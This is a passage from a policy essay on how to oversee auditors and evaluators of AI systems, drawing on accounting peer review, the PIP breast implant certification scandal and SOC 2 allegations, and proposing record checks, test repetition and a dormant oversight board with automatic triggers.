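Raji and colleagues found that every scheme they examined where a company chose and paid its outside auditor used accreditation. They prefer accreditation to government licensing for AI, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of workers and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. Several studies found that changes in the licensing of American accountants had no meaningful effect on their quality. Accreditation can also coexist with a regulator, as it does in financial auditing.

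European medical device regulation shows the risk of officially recognising auditors with too little scrutiny. Before selling a riskier device, a manufacturer must involve a "notified body", an organisation that a government has designated to check manufacturers. The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a similar role for some high-risk AI systems.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. PIP was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The scandal broke in 2010 and affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). A British report found that PIP's implants ruptured twice as often as others.

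The courts disagreed about whether the certifier was to blame. DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015) reports that a French appeals court found the certifier had "fulfilled its obligations". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that, under the rules at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. It had to take further steps only if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules.

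In February 2021 a French appeals court ruled against TÜV, saying the certifier should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reports that another appeals court found TÜV negligent that May. In 2023 a court ordered TÜV to pay 13 victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

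The threat of lawsuits may make certifiers more careful. In *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the law firm CMS warned notified bodies that they might be liable for failing to catch a fraud that a thorough inspection would have exposed. But liability came too late to protect the women who received PIP's implants. An overseer with no knowledge of silicone chemistry could have read TÜV's files earlier and asked why it had not compared PIP's purchases with its production.

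Defenders of accreditation can fairly reply that Europe improved the system. In September 2013 the European Commission clarified the criteria for notified bodies and the checks they should make, according to EUbusiness' *Improving the safety of medical devices* (2013). In its recommendation, a copy of which Lexaris published, the Commission admitted that notified bodies behaved differently and set benchmarks for unannounced audits. The Commission also describes joint assessments of the notified bodies, which ran from December 2013 to January 2017.

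*Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* reports that the EU's stricter law on medical devices became mandatory in May 2021. Very few notified bodies had qualified to certify devices when the new rules took effect, so manufacturers faced delays in getting certificates, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the European Union. Illinois could have the same problem in 2028 if it insists on highly qualified AI auditors, since few organisations have the necessary experience.

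For AI, accreditation also depends on having something useful to certify. Hadfield and Clark complain that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that British certifiers use, requires companies to adopt policies and goals such as fairness but doesn't set technical thresholds for meeting them.

### Testing by governments

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. They found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the possible harm was great, the risks were uncertain, the evidence was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. Private auditors did most of the work where these conditions were weaker and there were many products to check, as with radio devices.

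They therefore divide the work of checking AI between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies should take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as those to national security, especially when the tests require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could examine companies' governance, most of their security and their models' scores on standard benchmarks. A public body would accredit these auditors and set quality standards for them.

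Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for this. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which gave 600 to 900 people based on aviation regulation and 100 to 200 based on medical device regulation. They call these estimates rough, and the industry has grown a great deal since then.

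Their study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't assess whether the arrangement works. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, but one of the worst oversight failures Hadfield and Clark identify also occurred in aviation.

Government testers can also overlook important problems. The American standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began to do so after outside researchers published an audit called *Gender Shades*. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Governments should therefore not have a monopoly on testing, even if they have the best access.

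Stein and colleagues respond to doubts about government skill by arguing that public bodies will learn by doing the tests, and can draw on accredited experts from universities and companies when they need more people. The EU has a version of this arrangement. Under its AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission's AI Office to a general-purpose model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

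Unlike an audit board, the panel is mainly concerned with AI models rather than the assessors who test them, but its members could still help oversee those assessors. A board's inspectors may be good at finding missing records and conflicts of interest but unable to judge whether an evaluator chose a sensible test for biological risk. A panel of scientists is better suited to judge that, provided its members have no financial ties to the developers or the evaluators.

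Government testers also need someone to check them. New York's State Comptroller exposed the city's weak enforcement of its hiring law because the Comptroller was independent of the department responsible for enforcing it. A national testing institute would benefit from similar reviews by an outside public auditor with the clearance to read its files.

### What an inspector could check while methods are unsettled

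Checking assessors' independence is the easiest place to start because it doesn't require agreement on how to test a model. An inspector could read the assessor's contract with the developer, look for free credits, shareholdings and other business ties, and ask staff about job offers.

An assessor should also keep records of which version of the model it tested, the instructions it gave, the model's responses, and any changes it made to the test during testing. Inspectors could compare these records with evidence from other sources, as TÜV could have compared PIP's gel purchases with its production. For example, if an evaluator reported 10,000 attempts at a task but the developer's usage logs recorded only 1,000, the evaluator would have to explain the difference.

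An inspector could then compare the records with the published report. If an evaluator ran five tests and the model did badly on two, a report that mentioned only the other three would be misleading. Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing the results. An inspector could use this plan to find tests the assessor dropped or criteria it changed. There may be a good reason for a change, but readers should know about it.

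Finally, inspectors could repeat a sample of the tests, or have another assessor do so with the same access. Brundage and colleagues propose repeating whole audits in this way. The developer would need to keep the version of the model that the first assessor tested. The results might not match exactly, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. If an evaluator reported that a model succeeded in 30 out of 200 attempts at a hacking task, and an inspector got 36 out of 200, chance could easily explain the gap. If the inspector got 80, the two tests must have differed in some way.

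Repeating a test successfully does not show that the test was worth doing. If a careless evaluator asks a model a few easy questions about cyberattacks, an inspector who repeats the test will get much the same answers and confirm that the record is accurate, even though the test was poor.

Even precise standards can leave this problem unsolved. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. An inspector could easily check both numbers, but a model could pass and still help an attacker whose phrasing the questions did not cover. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how such requirements will affect the quality of AI systems.

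Experts judging whether an assessor chose the right tests have to consider how someone might misuse the model, how hard the assessor tried to bring out its abilities and what the assessor left untested. Reasonable experts will disagree about all three. An inspector could require the assessor to explain these choices, and a scientific panel or a second assessor could criticise them. But it would be unfair to discipline an assessor for using a method that many competent colleagues would also have chosen.

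An overseer should keep the two kinds of judgement separate in its published findings. Otherwise, readers could mistake a clean inspection for proof that the AI model was safe. Investors could have made a similar mistake when Andersen passed its peer review.

### Five developers and eight assessors

The small size of the frontier AI industry affects how an inspector should work. If five major developers each had one legally required audit and three evaluations of new models a year, there would be 20 major assessments. If eight assessors shared them, four would do three each and the other four would do two each.

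We would learn very little about any of the eight assessors from a deficiency rate like the PCAOB's. Suppose they are all equally good and each assessment has a 20% chance of being deficient. An assessor that does three assessments has a 51% chance of a perfect record, a 38% chance of one deficiency and a 10% chance of two or three. One assessor could easily have a published rate of 0% and another 33% by luck alone.

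Combining all 20 assessments would not help much. If four were deficient, the observed rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. Even if the true rate were 20% and stayed there the next year, there would be a 21% chance of finding two or fewer deficient assessments, and the overseer might announce that it had cut the rate in half.

There are so few major assessments that an AI overseer could review every one. If three inspectors spent four weeks on each, the 20 reviews would take 240 weeks of work, which five or six full-time inspectors could do in a year. Unlike the PCAOB, the overseer could therefore avoid the distortions that come from choosing risky audits to inspect.

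Universal review would also remove one of the temptations in the KPMG case. An assessor that knew inspectors would read all its files would have no use for a list of coming inspections. It might still try to learn which tests the inspectors planned to repeat, so they should choose those tests at random after it has handed over its records.

Repeating every test would cost far more than reviewing the files. Stein and colleagues assume that some assessments will need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. The overseer could review all the files but repeat only a few tests, giving priority to those that influenced a decision to release a model.

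It should then publish a written finding on each assessment instead of a rate. Hiding the names would achieve little, because readers could often guess which of five developers a report described. The inspectors would have to leave out technical secrets, but they could still say that an assessor had failed to keep its records or disclose a conflict of interest.

This plan would not suit every kind of AI audit. If thousands of employers or hospitals needed audits, an overseer would have to inspect a sample of them, and deficiency rates would become more informative as the number of audits grew.

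### Open research and audits required by law

Self-regulation suits open evaluation research, in which evaluators publish their methods and results and others can test the same model. Rivals can repeat the work and publish corrections, so readers don't have to rely on an inspector. The AI Evaluator Forum's rules on access and disclosure help, as do peer review and public criticism. Some dangerous test questions must stay secret, but researchers can often share them with a few trusted colleagues.

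A compulsory licence for this research would probably do more harm than good, because it would add costs for small groups and might exclude the outsiders who notice what official testers have missed. Raji and colleagues similarly warn against giving access only to academics, because journalists, law firms and public interest groups ask different questions.

Audits required by law need an outside overseer with legal powers, because developers have to buy them whether or not they want good ones, and the public usually can't see enough evidence to judge them. The overseer should register auditors, read the files of every major audit, discipline bad auditors and publish its findings. A compulsory fee on large developers could pay for this. It would be reasonable to require accreditation for entry, but the PIP case shows that someone must keep checking auditors after they qualify.

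An existing agency could house an overseer with so few inspectors if it could pay enough to attract people who might otherwise work for a developer. If it could not, the nonprofit that Brundage and colleagues propose would be the better choice. Either could hire practising assessors to judge difficult technical questions, as long as it chose and paid them itself. In 2002, the Public Oversight Board suggested the same arrangement for small American audit firms.

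Governments should run some of the most sensitive tests themselves, particularly those involving classified weapons information that private auditors might not be allowed to see.

It is harder to decide which structure fits confidential evaluations that developers commission voluntarily, such as METR's inquiry at OpenAI. No law requires them, but outsiders cannot repeat them, and the public may rely on them heavily. Assessors could invite the overseer to inspect this work and say in their reports whether the inspection took place. They would need the developer's permission to show its secrets to the overseer, so they should ask for it in the original contract, before either side knows what the evaluation will find.

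## Which signs of failure would justify an external board

Legally required audits need an outside overseer from the start. Voluntary evaluations can begin under self-regulation, but someone must then decide when self-regulation has failed. American accountants kept control of peer review until Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and Arthur Andersen, which audited both companies, passed its last review while it was itself collapsing. It would be better to agree on the signs of failure in advance, before anyone knows whom they will count against.

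Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so a measurement is only useful alongside a check that could rule that explanation out.

| Warning sign | Measure | Who could collect it | Innocent explanation | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews almost never fail anyone | Share of serious deficiencies that reviewers catch | Outside experts who re-read a random sample | The assessors are good | The experts find serious faults the reviewers missed |
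| The overseen can cut the overseer's budget | Share of income they can withhold, and the dates of any cuts | A public auditor | Ordinary savings | The cut follows an unwelcome inquiry |
| Clean reports come shortly before serious incidents | Share of clean reports among systems with and without later incidents | An agency that collects incident reports | The developer hid the problem, or it arose later | The assessor's files contain warnings it ignored |
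| Assessors have hidden financial ties | Ties that come to light after a report | An overseer with access to contracts and accounts | A clerical slip or a trivial sum | The assessor knew about a substantial tie |
| Developers switch to lenient assessors | Rate of switching after critical and favourable reports | A register of all assessments, including abandoned ones | Price, expertise or planned rotation | A neutral assessor agrees with the critic who lost the work |
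| Others cannot repeat the results | Share of repeated tests that differ by more than chance | Another assessor with the same access | The model or testing software has changed | The gap remains on a preserved copy of the original |
| Known misconduct goes unpunished | Time from a proven violation to a penalty | A public auditor who can read the case files | A confidential investigation is under way | The files show that nobody is pursuing the case |

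The budget sign can be identified without statistics. In 2000, the accountants' association refused to pay for the Public Oversight Board's special reviews, and that one refusal was enough to show that the board could not investigate its funders.

Withholding information can weaken an overseer in a similar way. In New York, a state committee monitors the peer reviews that accounting firms still undergo. A draft report in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026) says that the body running most of these reviews gives the committee only limited information. The committee also wanted to compare the state's list of registered firms with the list of firms in the review programme, but the AICPA could not supply a complete programme list. Without it, an overseer cannot easily tell which firms have escaped review.

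The same committee referred 31 cases to the state's disciplinary office in 2025, so it has some power. Measuring unpunished misconduct would require knowing how many of those referrals led to a penalty and how long that took.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a reviewer reads 30 audits and reports nothing seriously wrong. Either the audits were good or the reviewer was bad. The chance of such a record is:

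(1 − pd)^n

Here p is the share of audits that are seriously deficient, d is the chance that the reviewer reports the problem in a deficient audit, and n is the number of audits reviewed. A reviewer's d may be low because they lack skill or are reluctant to criticise a colleague. The chance that any one audit leads to a finding is pd, so the chance of no findings in n audits is (1 − pd)^n.

A reviewer who finds no serious deficiencies in 30 audits may be missing them. If 10% of audits are seriously deficient, a reviewer who catches every deficient audit has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of finding none in 30, while one who catches only a fifth of them has about a 55% chance (0.98^30). A clean record is therefore about 13 times as likely with the weak reviewer. Someone who had thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely should now be about 93% sure that the reviewer with the clean record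 is weak.

That conclusion depends heavily on p. If only 2% of audits are deficient, the perfect reviewer has a 55% chance of a clean record and the weak one has an 89% chance. The same person should then be only 62% sure that the reviewer is weak. If they think 2% and 10% are equally plausible values for p, they should be 71% sure.

55% appears twice because only the product of p and d matters. A perfect reviewer of very good audits and a weak reviewer of mediocre ones can have the same chance of a clean record, and reading more audits would not show which is which. The formula also assumes that deficiencies are independent. If all 30 audits came from one careful firm, a clean record would be much less suspicious.

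Measuring d directly avoids this problem, and the AICPA does so in its peer review programme, which covers about 17,700 firms. For some reviews, an expert re-reads an audit after the peer reviewer has finished and compares their conclusions. The sample comes from kinds of audit that reviewers must always include, such as those of employee benefit plans, so it is not typical of all audits.

According to the AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025), experts found in 2015 that 47 of 85 randomly chosen audits departed materially from professional standards. Peer reviewers had caught 26 of the 47, or 55%. They caught 80% in 2019 but only 52% (12 of 23) in 2023. The AICPA says its checks and training have made reviewers better. The results up to 2019 fit that claim. The later ones raise some doubt, but 23 deficient audits are too few to prove a decline.

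With the 2023 values, a reviewer would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding nothing in 30 audits. Even a reviewer who caught one deficient audit in ten would have only a 32% chance of finding nothing. A clean record over 30 audits in this part of auditing would therefore be a strong reason to distrust the reviewer.

The pass rates for whole firms were much more reassuring than the experts' findings. From 2022 to 2024, 82% of the firms that had full reviews passed without a deficiency and only 6% failed. Both results can be true because a firm can pass despite one bad audit, which also makes the pass rate a poor measure of how many bad audits there are.

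The US Department of Labor also helped expose the problem in 2015, when it reported a higher rate of substandard benefit plan audits than peer reviewers had found. The AICPA then drew its own sample and agreed, according to *Be prepared*, an article on peer review. A profession can measure its own reviewers honestly, but it may need an outsider to prompt it to do so.

Nobody knows p or d for AI assessments. There will be few cases to study, but even a few can be informative. For example, experts might re-read AI assessments and find four serious deficiencies, all of which the reviewer had missed. A reviewer who normally catches half of such deficiencies would miss all four only about 6% of the time.

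### Clean reports before a collapse

In September 2025 the car parts supplier First Brands collapsed, and it emerged that financial transactions had masked more than $10 billion of debt. Its auditor, BDO, had given it a clean opinion six months earlier. Bloomberg Tax's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* reports that BDO defended its audit and denied knowing about the hidden financing. BDO also said that auditors struggle to detect fraud that managers deliberately conceal.

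The timing alone cannot disprove BDO's explanation. An investigator would have to read the audit files to see whether BDO had evidence of the debt and failed to pursue it.

A single failure after a clean audit opinion is easy to overinterpret, because most audited companies get clean opinions. Suppose that assessors give clean reports to 90 of 100 AI systems, and that ten of the 100 later cause serious incidents. If the reports were unrelated to risk, about nine of those ten systems would still have had clean ones. If only four had them, the reports would have been a useful warning. Any measure of how often assessors fail must therefore include systems that caused no serious incidents. It also requires reports with conclusions clear enough to classify, since a report that lists test results without saying whether they are acceptable could never be counted as wrong.

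### The SOC 2 allegations

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how well a service company protects its customers' data, among other things. Large clients often require one before they will buy from a software company, including an AI company. The company has a reason to want the report quickly and cheaply, and the client who relies on it sees little of the accountant's work.

In March 2026 an anonymous author claiming to be a former client accused Delve, a startup that sells software to automate compliance work, of fraud. The author alleged that Delve generated fake compliance reports and misrepresented the auditors behind them, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve's founders denied this and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". TechInformed reported that the company also said it does not conduct audits and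 that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports.

Established outlets have reported the accusations against Delve but have not confirmed that they are true. *Greenboard raises $15.5 million to keep compliance from slowing down business* (Kubinec, 2026), in *Fortune*, says only that Delve "has faced allegations of cutting corners". Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* attributes the claims to the anonymous posts and says that Delve disputes them. The case therefore can't count as a proven failure of assurance.

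The Delve case still helps show what evidence would settle such a dispute. One accusation was that different clients received identical reports, and Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Shared wording could well have an innocent explanation, but it would be much harder to explain why companies with different risks had the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests.

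The AICPA has told peer reviewers to look for this pattern, without naming Delve. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If the timetable looks unreasonably short or other warning signs appear, the reviewer may need to compare about five engagements from different partners. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early, starting in June.

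Its concern is supported by firmer evidence than the anonymous posts. Accountants were already warning about fast, cheap reports in February, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Peer reviewers had also found material faults in 7% of the SOC engagements they examined in 2022, 16% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The work may have got worse, or reviewers may have looked harder. Either way, the profession had evidence of a growing problem well before the scandal. Its response will fairly test whether a self-regulating profession can act on a warning in time.

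A security breach at a certified company does not by itself show that the certification was wrong. LiteLLM makes open-source software for connecting to AI models. Attackers infected that software with malware, and Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that Delve had been responsible for the company's security certifications. But the malware came in through a compromised outside component, which can happen even to a company with good controls. LiteLLM has since obtained a new report from an independent auditor, according to its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, but this does not show whether the old report was accurate.

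### Which signs AI assessors already show

The best-documented sign of failure among AI assessors is that others can't repeat their results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November study, so no outsider could redo the analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. It found that in three joint testing exercises by national AI safety institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. The other institutes may still have been able to repeat the work, and secrecy is sometimes justified. But these results have not been independently repeated, so mistakes could have gone unnoticed.

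There is also at least one clear case of hidden funding, in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. METR publishes its funding rules, but no outsider has the power to check any evaluator's disclosures against its accounts. One known case among a few dozen organisations is not enough to estimate how common hidden ties are.

New York's bias auditors show two other signs. One auditor has apparently never failed a tool in a published audit, and the city is not known to have penalised the auditors who guessed applicants' race or sex. The guessing was misconduct, but it went unpunished partly because the law gives the city little power over auditors.

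AI evaluators have no overseer whose budget anyone could cut, but developers can withdraw the evaluators' access. METR admitted being cautious in drafting its OpenAI report, which is a milder version of the same problem.

Usable data is lacking for two of the signs. Developers do not have to report which evaluators they have approached, rejected or dropped, so an outsider can't tell whether they are avoiding strict ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, but without a register of these contacts it would be hard to know whether the terms worked. There also seems to be no public record that matches assessments with later incidents. Illinois's first audit summaries, due in 2028 at the earliest, might supply a few cases.

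This evidence shows that outsiders could not tell if most AI evaluators did poor work. It does not show that most do, so it is a good reason to start collecting data on evaluators but a weak reason to start punishing them.

### Acting early or waiting for a scandal

People who want to delay an external board have two serious worries. An early board may turn immature methods into rules that nobody updates, as with New York's bias audit rules, and a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) raises the second worry and also cites the New York law as a warning.

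Compliance costs could also drive out small assessors. The small audit firms that quit when PCAOB oversight began tended to be the weaker ones, but in AI the small organisations include some of the most skilled evaluators. Losing four out of eight would leave developers with hardly any choice.

The case against waiting for a scandal is that people will already have been hurt by then. Enron's investors lost their money before Congress acted, and women had already received PIP's implants when Europe tightened its checks on certifiers. An AI failure could be much worse, and the victims might have had no dealings with the developer.

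Waiting also makes sense only if a scandal will lead to reform. Congress created the PCAOB within months of Enron's bankruptcy, but the British government dropped its plan for a stronger regulator eight years after Carillion collapsed. Even when legislators act quickly, they tend to design the new body around the most recent failure.

Opponents of an external board are right that detailed testing standards and costly licences could do real damage if they came too early. Supporters are right about lighter powers, such as requiring evaluators and auditors to keep records, disclose funding and let experts re-read a sample of assessments. These measures would cost much less, would not commit anyone to a particular method, and would produce the evidence needed to decide whether stronger powers were justified.

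### Three ways to set the trigger

A law could set a fixed trigger, such as a number of deficient assessments, and give a board full powers once assessors reached it. Everybody would know the rule in advance, and companies would have less opportunity to lobby against it during a crisis. But a badly chosen trigger could reward bad reviewers.

Suppose the board takes over if reviewers report four or more serious deficiencies among 20 assessments in a year. If 30% of assessments are deficient and reviewers catch all of them, the board has an 89% chance of taking over. If reviewers catch only a fifth, the chance falls to 3%, so worse reviewing makes outside control less likely.

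A better trigger would be the number of deficient assessments that reviewers miss. For example, experts could re-read assessments until they found ten with serious deficiencies, and the board would take over if reviewers had missed six or more. Reviewers who catch 80% of deficiencies would trigger the takeover by bad luck less than 1% of the time, while those who catch 20% would trigger it 97% of the time. The drawback is that, with 20 assessments a year and 20% of them deficient, finding ten would take about two and a half years, even if the experts read everything.

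Some triggers need no sample. The board could take over if assessors or developers cut off money or records during an inquiry, or if a proven case of serious misconduct went a year without a penalty or a published reason for the delay. These rules are harder to game, though the law would have to specify who decides whether misconduct is proven, and that should not be the profession's own disciplinary body.

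Instead of setting a fixed trigger, the law could schedule a review for a set date, perhaps three years after self-regulation begins. A public auditor could weigh all the signs together, consider innocent explanations and notice problems that nobody had foreseen. This flexibility suits a field that changes as fast as AI. But the government can ignore the result, as Britain largely did with the Kingman review's proposals for legislation. Legislators could reduce this risk by making self-regulation expire unless they vote to renew it.

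A dormant board would exist in law, with its powers defined but mostly inactive. A small staff could collect records, arrange the expert checks and learn the subject, which would save a year or more in an emergency. The threat of external oversight might also improve behaviour, as it did among American accountants.

However, a government may leave a reserve power unused. The British government went at least 14 years without using its power to make companies fund the audit regulator. If a minister has to activate the board, developers can delay it just by persuading the minister to wait.

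A dormant board with both automatic triggers and a scheduled review would work best. From its first day, the board should be able to collect records and commission expert checks, with funding that neither assessors nor developers can withhold. Missed deficiencies, obstruction or unpunished misconduct should automatically activate its disciplinary powers, and the scheduled review should catch any failures that don't set off the triggers. The board should not gain the power to set testing standards until that review, because repeated bad assessments can reveal a problem without showing how to test a model properly.
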